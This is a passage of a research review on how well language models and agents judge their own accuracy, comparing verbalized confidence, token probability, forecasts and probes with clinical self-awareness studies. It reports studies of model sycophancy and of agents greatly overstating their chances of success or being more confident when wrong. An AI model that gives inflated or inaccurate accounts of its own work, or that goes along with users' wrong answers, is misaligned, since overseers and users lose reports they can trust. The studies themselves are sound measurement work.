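Discrimination depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. The usual score, which Ownsworth and colleagues reported, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Here it is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. The table gives 494 × 498 pairs of right and wrong answers. The right answer has higher confidence in 60% of the pairs, the two tie in 35%, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 5%. The AUROC is therefore 0.60 + 0.175, or about 0.77, where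 chance gives 0.5. The (C − D) / (C + D) score from the Alzheimer's studies ignores ties and would be 0.84 for the same answers, so the two scales are not interchangeable.

If the model had written 50% and 51% instead of 5% and 95%, its AUROC would be the same. A model that states 60% for every answer and is right 60% of the time has no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.5.

Cacioli calls this result exploratory because the planned version of the experiment had failed. In that version, the model was trained only on questions where its most common answer was right. Nearly every example had a high confidence, so the model learned to state 95% whatever the question. The successful version also reduced the model's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points.

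Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for agreement among the ten answers. That doesn't make the other measures pointless, because the agreement score counts how many of the ten were right, which requires the answer key. A researcher without the key can only count how many answers match one another. On 729 of the 2,000 training questions, the model was wrong all ten times, and if it repeated the same mistake, the matching answers would look like knowledge.

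Scores that don't need an answer key perform worse. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues' entropy over meanings had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for P(True). In Kim and Kang's study, the AUROC of the token score rose from 0.568 after a bare question to 0.757 after the original prompt, so the preceding text changed the ranking of the answers as well as the level of the scores.

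AUROC is a fairer test of token probability than calibration error is. A probability of 0.5 for the text "Paris" is the model's chance of producing that text, not an estimate that Paris is right half the time, so a large calibration error may only show that the researcher has treated the first kind of probability as the second.

### Before, during and after a task

To study forecasts, Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer each question 30 times and recorded the share of right answers. They trained an extra output of the model to predict that share from the question alone, and called the prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know". After training on trivia, it had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a story-completion task.

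A forecast can be accurate without any self-knowledge if the model has learned which questions are hard for everyone. To check for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at forecasting its own results than the other's, which suggests a small amount of knowledge specific to the model.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extended P(IK) to agents, models that work through long tasks in many steps using tools. Their measure is P(IS), the probability that "I succeed":

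P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at the task | the information available so far)

They asked for this estimate on 100 programming tasks. Before the work began, the estimator could read the task and the existing code but could not run or change anything. During the work it received the steps taken so far, and afterwards the finished change to the code.

The estimator was a different agent built on the same model, and it had no record of the work beyond what the researchers gave it. Its rating after the task is therefore more like a review of a colleague's work than a patient's rating of a test he has just taken. Its forecast is more like a patient's prediction before a first attempt, except that the estimator could also inspect the code.

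Most of the estimates were far too high. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts averaged 99%, but it succeeded on 22% of the tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73% after the work was done, but it succeeded on 35%. Telling GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs instead of checking that the code was right made it more cautious but no better at telling working changes from faulty ones. Its estimates fell by 0.12 on faulty changes and 0.11 on working ones. Its calibration error improved from 0.42 to 0.30, but its AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.55.

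Confidence ratings made during a task need a definition of success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses the chance, at each step, that the whole task will succeed given everything that has happened so far. Rating whether the current step is right would work poorly, because a long task can be solved in many ways and a step may be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that such ratings become informative only near the end. Between the first 70% of a task and its last step, average confidence rose by 15 points when the agent succeeded and fell by 6 points when it failed.

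### Where verbalized confidence comes from

Researchers can't see the token probabilities of most deployed models, so they often have to rely on verbalized confidence. A model might derive its stated confidence from the same probabilities that produced the answer, or it might evaluate the answer separately. Neuroscientists debate the same question about people, and call the two possibilities the first-order and second-order accounts of confidence.

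The difference matters for detecting errors. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) points out that when software always picks the most probable token, the chosen answer has the highest confidence by definition. A model with only that confidence signal could have low confidence in an answer but no basis for judging it a mistake.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, investigated this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, a larger model in the same family as Cacioli's. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and then a request to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A model processes text from left to right, so if confidence is present at the line break, the model computed it before reading the request.

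For every token, each layer of a model (this one has 62) calculates a long list of numbers called activations. Kumaran and colleagues took the average activations for the 25 answers with the highest stated confidence and subtracted the average for the 25 with the lowest. Adding this difference to the activations at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the stated confidence. The same change one token later had no effect. The line break mattered most in layers 21 to 25 and the last token of the prompt in layers 30 to 35, which suggests that the information moves from the line break to the last token.

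In another experiment, the researchers replaced the line-break activations for a high-confidence answer with those from a low-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Cutting the connection between the end of the prompt and the question and answer changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than a control did. With a shorter prompt, cutting the connection to the line break changed the rating in about 21% of cases.

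These results are good evidence that the model forms a confidence signal as it finishes the answer and retrieves it when the prompt asks for a rating. The 21% effect is modest, and the researchers don't claim that this is the only way the model produces a rating. The prompt also opened by announcing an answer the model had given earlier, which may hint that a rating will follow.

The signal seems to reflect more than token probability. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, a correlation of 0.32, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Measurement error accounts for only a little of the weak link between token probability and stated confidence. Two sets of ratings of the same answers correlated at 0.63, and treating that as the ratings' reliability raises the correlation to 0.32 / √0.63, or about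 0.40. Changing the activations just before the answer, which produce its first token, had no effect on the rating.

This further evaluation did not make stated confidence more accurate than the average token log-probability. Their AUROCs were 0.71 and 0.75, respectively. A second-order signal can therefore draw on more information without being better at identifying wrong answers.

The timing differs in multiple-choice questions. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), activations at the last token before the answer predicted both verbalized confidence and token probability, each well beyond what could be predicted from the other. By then the model has seen the answer options, so it can start evaluating them before it picks one. At the last token of the question, before the options, the activations predicted almost nothing.

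A later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), examines what the signal estimates. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later they saw their answers again and chose whether to give them to a user or say "I don't know". Verbalized confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token probability showed no such difference.

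A simple alternative explanation is that a model withholds every answer whose confidence falls below some threshold. Its confidence would then predict the choice very well even if it were only a noisy estimate of being right. Kumaran tested this on four models that don't write out their reasoning by removing the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49), so stated confidence seems to contain something besides an estimate of being right.

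Kumaran calls this component readiness to commit. However, the rating and the choice both come from asking a model to judge its own answer, so any habit in how it responds to such requests would raise the agreement between them, much as a pessimistic relative can raise two scores for the same patient.

The other four models write out their reasoning before answering, which makes token probability a poor standard of comparison for them. Once a model has reasoned its way to option B, "B" is a likely next token whether or not the reasoning was sound. Kumaran notes that the uncertainty in such models is spread across the reasoning, and that researchers have not agreed on what to use instead of token probability. Kumaran is the first author of all four papers on this mechanism, so confirmation from another group would make the evidence much stronger.

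### Accuracy and stated confidence as directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined the internals of models from three families (Llama, Qwen and Mistral) with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a linear probe as a search for the direction in that space that best predicts some quantity. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite.

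Miao and Ungar had the models answer each question 50 times, measured how often the answers were right, and trained a probe to predict that rate. A second probe predicted the confidence a model stated when told to rate its chances without solving the problem. In the Qwen model, the probes explained 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to state its confidence accurately but fails to use it.

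Stated confidence and accuracy can be correlated even if their directions are orthogonal, just as height and weight lie on perpendicular axes of a graph although taller people tend to be heavier. The correlation depends on how activations vary from question to question, which the angle between two probes doesn't measure. When Miao and Ungar instead found the directions by comparing average activations for high and low values of each quantity, the directions were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26.

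When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the similarity reached −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging it. But their prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had produced any reasoning. So the reversal must come from the instructions, and perhaps also from the different text at the point of measurement.

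These results need not contradict those of Kumaran and colleagues, because Miao and Ungar's models forecast their success before an attempt, while Gemma rated an answer that was already in the prompt.

Miao and Ungar's most practical result is a method for correcting a model's stated confidence. For each question, they used the accuracy probe to estimate the chance that the model would answer correctly, then adjusted the activations until the stated confidence was close to that estimate. On mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in the Llama model, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. The probe has to learn from questions that someone has already marked. Miao and Ungar leave open whether the method works in larger models or on tasks without a checkable answer.

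## Whether the AI measures disagree in the same way

Suppose a language model forecasts that it will get five of ten questions right, then gets six right. It states 95% confidence after each answer. Its token probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for the right answers and 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 for the wrong ones.

| Measure | Average | Overconfidence (average minus 60%) | Discrimination (AUROC) |
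|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 95% | +35 points | 0.50 |
| Token probability | 71% | +11 points | 0.85 |
| Forecast | 50% | −10 points | Undefined |

There are 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher token probability in 19 pairs and ties in three. Counting each tie as half, this gives token probability a score of (19 + 1.5) / 24, or about 0.85. Stated confidence ties in every pair, so its score is 0.50. The forecast is one number for the whole set, so it can't be used to rank the questions.

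The forecast comes closest to the true score, and token probability is the only measure that helps identify the wrong answers. The correlation between stated confidence and token probability is undefined because stated confidence never changes.

### Stated confidence, token probability and repeated answers

In real models, the correlation between stated confidence and token probability is often low. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, found 0.32. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, found even less agreement in translation. Two open models from 2024, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, had translated English sentences into five languages, and human annotators had marked the errors. The researchers asked each model for its confidence in five ways. When the model gave a number for each word, the ratings correlated with token probability at 0.13 on average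 for Aya23 and 0.16 for Llama3-70B. The other four ways gave averages between −0.07 and 0.12.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for figures this low, since each language had more than 500 test sentences. Doubt about wording is a better explanation, because many sentences have several good translations. The ratings were also coarse, with both models rating only in tenths and Aya23 almost always in fifths. The researchers didn't tell the models that the translations were their own.

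Neither kind of measure found many of the marked errors. On a scale where 1 is perfect, both averaged between 0.10 and 0.17, compared with about 0.05 for guessing. Two measures that each correlated at 0.2 with correctness, and had nothing else in common, would correlate at only 0.04 with each other. So if both kinds of measure are mostly noise, we would expect them to agree only weakly.

*Oops, Wait* (2026) is a counterexample. It compared models' stated confidence with a score based on the probabilities of words in their written reasoning that tend to go with right or wrong solutions. The two had strong positive correlations in every model tested. But this score tracks how the reasoning is going, whereas the other studies used the probability of the answer itself. "Token probability" can therefore refer to different measures, much as "informant discrepancy" covers questionnaires that agree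 only moderately.

Researchers also disagree about which measure is better at identifying right answers. In Kim and Kang's study, this depended on the text before the answer. Stated confidence, with an average AUROC of 0.702, beat token probability when the probability was computed after a bare question, but not when it was computed after the prompt that had produced the answer. Switching between these two texts reversed which measure was better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, by more than chance would explain. Most of the effect came from the instructions in the prompt, such as a request for a short answer.

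*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared three measures on the same 50 difficult science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement among repeated answers, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). The 95% interval for the highest correlation runs from about 0.03 to 0.54, so the order could easily be different in another sample. Stated confidence did best on another test, which measures how many errors remain if we keep only the most confident answers.

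### Training Gemma to state its own consistency

A model might state its confidence badly because it lacks the relevant information or because it has the information but doesn't use it. Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to base its confidence on how often it was right in ten tries at a question, which helps to tell these two causes apart.

Cacioli had registered the plan in advance, including a rule for when to stop. The planned training made discrimination worse, so under the rule Cacioli should have stopped. Instead, Cacioli ran an unplanned version that also used the questions the model usually got wrong, and published both results. The table compares the signals on 1,000 new trivia questions.

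| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.554 |
| Stated confidence, planned training | 0.509 |
| Stated confidence, unplanned training | 0.774 |
| Stated confidence, unplanned training with shuffled targets | 0.501 |
| Entropy of the probabilities for the first token | 0.701 |
| Probes of the model's activations (six versions) | 0.619 to 0.837 |
| Share of ten answers that were right (needs the answer key) | 0.999 |

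The probes and the first-token entropy show that the untrained model already had information about its accuracy that its stated confidence did not reflect. The version with shuffled targets rules out the possibility that the model had only learned to vary its confidence numbers.

The model seems to have learned which questions are easy for it. Cacioli sorted the questions by how many of the ten answers were right and looked for an improvement within each group. In the hard group, AUROC changed by +0.18, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.37. In the middle group it changed by −0.23, and in the easy group the ratings varied too little to analyse. The trained ratings separated easy questions from hard ones but did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones on questions of similar difficulty.

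Training helped less on multiple-choice questions about school and professional subjects, where AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy on these questions rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, which is surprising because the training was meant to change confidence. Part of that gain may come from a change in how the model wrote its answers. The control doesn't settle this, because the model trained on shuffled targets gave readable answers to only 66 of 498 questions.

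*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports a larger improvement. The correlation between the models' confidence estimates and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. However, the models gave the earlier estimates in words, while the later ones came from a probe of their activations, so some of the gain may come from the change of format.

Improvement in several measures after training does not by itself show that they have a common cause. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one method raised the AUROC of a token-probability measure from 0.836 to 0.877 and cut the calibration error of a repeated-answers measure from 17.6 to 9.7 points. The first measure used the probabilities of the tokens in the confidence statement, and the second averaged the stated ratings across repeated answers, so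 both would improve if only the statements did. Two informant discrepancies likewise rise together when the patient's self-rating falls.

### Asking about effort and ability

In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) examined whether confidence is the right thing to ask about. They gave 12 models 38 tasks in eight areas, including coding, mathematics, science and understanding people. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10. Three concerned competence (effort, understanding and ability), three were more emotional (pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to its goals), and the last was confidence. The researchers scored effort in reverse, so that a low rating counted as a prediction of success.

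Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted success best, and the emotional ratings added little. On the standard tasks, the best rating beat confidence by an average of 10.1 AUROC points in proprietary models and 8.4 in open ones. On the hard tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points. Picking the best of several ratings exaggerates its advantage, but each model gave about 3,200 answers at each level of difficulty, so chance alone would add only a point or two.

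Effort ratings were also better calibrated than confidence and ability ratings, which were almost always too optimistic. Effort ratings were sometimes too pessimistic, but they came closest to the models' true performance. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, so effort ratings seem to depend on the model as well as the task.

A model could still do well by recognising the type of task. If it reports high effort on every mathematics problem and low effort on every word puzzle, its ratings will predict success across the 38 tasks, even if they don't predict which mathematics problems it gets wrong. Two checks partly address this concern. Effort was still most often the best predictor when the researchers looked at each area separately, and it kept most of its predictive value after they controlled for outside ratings of difficulty. But each area still contained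 several different tasks, so recognising the type of task could have helped there too.

Effort ratings worked best when the model had to reason, while ability or confidence ratings more often worked best when it had to recall a fact. A report of little effort is weak evidence that a recalled name is right.

These ratings came after the answer. To test whether such judgements help before answering, the researchers let six models decline hard questions, with or without a prompt to think first about confidence, effort, ability or all three. The table shows how often each model was right, as a percentage of the questions it chose to answer.

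| Model | Had to answer everything | Could decline | Thought about confidence | Thought about effort | Thought about all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT 5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 29.3 |
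| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

Compared with thinking about confidence, thinking about effort helped Claude a good deal, made little difference to most of the other models and slightly hurt Llama. Gemini and the open models gave ratings that predicted their success but seldom acted on them. A model can therefore give informative ratings and make little use of them, as Cacioli's untrained Gemma did.

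### Forecasts before, during and after a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning, because otherwise a model could solve the task in its reasoning and report the result as a forecast. Every model was overconfident, though most ranked the tasks by likely success better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better, except among the Claude models.

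Two studies let us compare forecasts with ratings of finished work. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 trivia questions, mathematics problems and logic puzzles. Kaddour and colleagues used programming tasks.

| Model and task | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
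| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, programming | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, programming | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, programming | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

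Discrimination was better after the answer in five of Kale's six comparisons, but worse in all three programming comparisons. The intervals are wide, about ±0.05 to ±0.09 for Kale's AUROCs and ±0.12 or more for most of the others, and only Claude's improvement on mathematics is clearly larger than chance. Kale also limited answers to 450 tokens, which may have cut off some longer solutions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the general pattern for questions, with modest gains after answering that were largest in mathematics.

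Working through a mathematics problem can reveal that it is harder than it looked. A finished code change may instead make the task seem easier than it is, because code can look plausible and still fail. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' examples, the forecasting agent gave a 45% chance of success and named a detail it was unsure how to find. The reviewing agent, which saw the finished code, gave 82%, but the code failed.

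Calibration and discrimination can also move in different directions during a task. At a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the programming tasks, the estimated chance of success for Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 58%, 37% and 17%, while its actual success rate was 27%. Discrimination fell from 0.62 to 0.52 over the same period, because confidence dropped about as much when the agent was going to succeed as when it was going to fail. Since the average estimate went from too high to too low, a researcher who asked only once, at the right moment, could have found almost perfect average calibration even though the agent could hardly tell success from failure.

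Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend in average confidence. They asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every action on 499 software tasks, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. These models rated their own work in progress, whereas Kaddour and colleagues used a separate agent. Four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure after submitting their work than at the first step.

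Neither an AUROC nor a calibration error shows how closely a forecast agrees with a later rating. A forecast and a rating could both have an AUROC of 0.6 and rank the tasks identically, or they could identify different failures. Predictions that agree can also be wrong. Before starting, the three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

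### Self-reports and later behaviour

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) studied what models report about their conduct rather than their accuracy. Their study shows that agreement can depend on whether both measures come from the same conversation. They tested 11 models on four tasks: a risky card game and tests of sycophancy (whether the model goes along with others' wrong answers), honesty (how it adjusts its stated confidence) and implicit bias.

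Before each task, the models answered questions about their attitudes and intentions towards the behaviour the task tested. Each model did this under 54 conditions, which varied the randomness of its answers, its general instructions and the policy the questions described. The researchers calculated correlations across these conditions within each model, then averaged them over models. They ran everything twice, first with the questions and task in one conversation and then in separate ones.

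| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Self-report, one setting against the other | Behaviour, one setting against the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

In the same conversation, the correlation averaged 0.40 across the first three tasks, about what psychologists find between people's intentions and behaviour. Answers to questions about broad personality traits, such as conscientiousness, predicted almost nothing (0.06 to 0.07 at best). For implicit bias, the correlation was negative, so models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers.

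When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, most of the link between them remained for honesty and none for sycophancy. This may be because a model's sycophancy in one setting did not predict its sycophancy in the other (−0.02, last column), and no questionnaire can predict a behaviour that doesn't repeat. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the earlier correlation arose because the model's answers to questions about a policy were still in its context when it began the task.

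If we treat the last two columns as the reliabilities of the two measures, we can roughly correct the correlations for unreliability. For honesty, this gives 0.53 / √(0.81 × 0.45), or about 0.88. The card game rises only to about 0.39, and implicit bias becomes about −0.92. The corrected figures are probably too large in magnitude, because each column compares a run in which the questions came first with one in which they didn't, so the columns also reflect the effect of context. Still, a raw correlation of 0.53 is consistent with a strong underlying link.

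Results varied widely between models, which the averages obscure. Only two of the 11, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link between self-reports and behaviour across separate conversations, at 0.65 and 0.66 over all the tasks. For Qwen 235B, the link fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models a character to play made their self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of cases, but it did not make their behaviour match those reports more closely. For honesty, the link weakened from 0.53 to 0.38.

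### Correlations across people, questions and models

We can't directly compare these correlations with those from the clinic. Tondelli and colleagues' correlation of 0.61 between interview and questionnaire used one pair of scores per patient, so it reflects how similarly the two measures rank people. Kumaran and colleagues' 0.32 comes from many answers by one model, so it reflects how similarly the measures rank that model's answers. Either correlation can be high while the other is low.

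Suppose three models answer 100 questions each and get 50, 70 and 90 right. The first states 50% confidence every time, the second 70% and the third 90%. Across the models, confidence and accuracy correlate perfectly. Within each model, confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.50. Yet pooling all 300 answers gives an AUROC of 0.71.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found a gap of this kind. Six models stated their confidence while judging which answers a 17-year-old had written. Their average confidence ranged from 62 to 88 out of 100, and a stated number was a far better guide to which model had given it than to whether the judgment was correct. Within each model, only Claude Fable 5's confidence had a significant positive correlation with correctness, at 0.12. For GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, the correlation was indistinguishable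 from zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were significantly more confident when they were wrong.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, training raised the AUROC of an agent's confidence at its first step from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. But when the agent tried the same task several times, its confidence at that step was no better than chance at telling successful attempts from failed ones. It had learned which tasks it tends to solve, much as Gemma learned which questions it tends to get right.

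In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) came closer to the clinical design by comparing 20 models on six sets of questions. They collected yes-or-no judgements of confidence and checked whether differences in confidence between models matched differences in performance. This relationship collapsed once they removed the questions on which all the models gave the same judgement. The models seem to share a sense of which questions are easy but to know little about their own strengths. Mathematics looked like an exception because the reasoning models solved the problems before stating their confidence.

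Kadavath and colleagues found a small amount of knowledge specific to each model, but they trained their models to make forecasts, while Moran and Whiting asked for confidence directly. The two results are compatible if models have some information about themselves that they report only after training.

To repeat the clinical comparison, a researcher would score each model on each measure, such as the AUROC of its stated confidence and the AUROC of its token probabilities, and correlate the scores across models. A sample of 20 models would be too small for a precise result, as Tondelli and colleagues' sample of 27 patients was. Models from one company may also resemble each other more than unrelated patients do, which would reduce the effective sample further.

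### Which clinical causes carry over

Unreliable ratings cause disagreement in both fields, but the problem is easier to solve with models. If one rating has a reliability of 0.63, as in Kumaran and colleagues' study, the average of ten has a reliability of about 0.94. A clinician can't do the same with a patient, who will remember earlier interviews or get tired.

*Blind Spots* (2026) uses this advantage by averaging five forecasts from a model for each computer task and comparing the average with the model's success rate over repeated attempts. Other studies don't use it. For example, *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of self-monitoring tests, gave each question to each model only once and lists a check of repeat reliability as future work.

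Narrow ranges are also a problem for AI measures, often a more extreme one. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts were so close to certain that they were almost no use for ranking tasks. Clinical questionnaires sometimes include checks for people who answer carelessly or give the same reply to everything. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) applies such checks to models and notes that earlier studies of models' confidence had not used them. In Cacioli's study, one such check classed Gemma's confidence ratings as invalid before training and indeterminate afterwards.

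Overconfidence scores share a flaw with the clinical performance discrepancy, in that both include the test result. AUROC avoids this, as the discrimination score did in the Alzheimer's studies.

Bias from relatives has no equivalent when researchers can check a model's answers against an answer key. Scoring still causes some errors. Kale needed native speakers to judge answers to 201 questions about local events in India's Marathi-speaking region, and Cacioli had to read answers in a different format after training. Unlike a stressed carer's opinion, these errors have no obvious reason to depend on what the model says about itself. A shared source, however, can raise agreement in both settings. In Kocielnik and colleagues' study, the earlier conversation raised agreement on sycophancy, much as a shared caregiver can in the clinic. A researcher who asks for a forecast and a later rating in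 one conversation takes the same risk.

Models' self-knowledge also depends on what they are judging. When Kale translated the trivia questions into Marathi, the calibration error of GPT-5.4's forecasts rose only from 0.20 to 0.21. On the questions about local events it was 0.42, and the forecasts ranked the questions little better than chance (0.52). This resembles a patient who is aware of one deficit and not another, but Kale notes that the local questions also differed from the others in several ways. If GPT-5.4 knew fewer of the answers, the same confidence would produce a larger error. Severity confounds dementia research in the same way.

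Token probability has no clear clinical counterpart. The nearest is perhaps the emotional Stroop task, which also doesn't rely on what people say about themselves. But a delay in naming a colour shows that a word matters to someone, while a token probability shows how strongly the model favours a piece of text. So we can't learn much about why a patient's interview and test comparison disagree from disagreement between a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities.

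Similar scores can also have different causes. Patients with Alzheimer's disease may keep overestimating themselves because they don't store memories of their failures. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming jobs in a row, chosen so that a model could do about half of them. Each job paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. By the ninth job, every model still predicted success more than half the time. But the earlier jobs and their results were still in the conversation, so the models had not lost the record of their failures, as a patient might.

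Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the jobs, although its stated confidence fell only a little. A patient who denies that his arm is paralyzed but avoids tasks that need it shows a similar mismatch, which researchers take as a sign of knowledge he can't or won't report. Barkan and colleagues have a simpler explanation for the model. Its choices were consistent with its stated confidence and a strong aversion to losses, so a small drop in confidence was enough to make it turn down many of the jobs.
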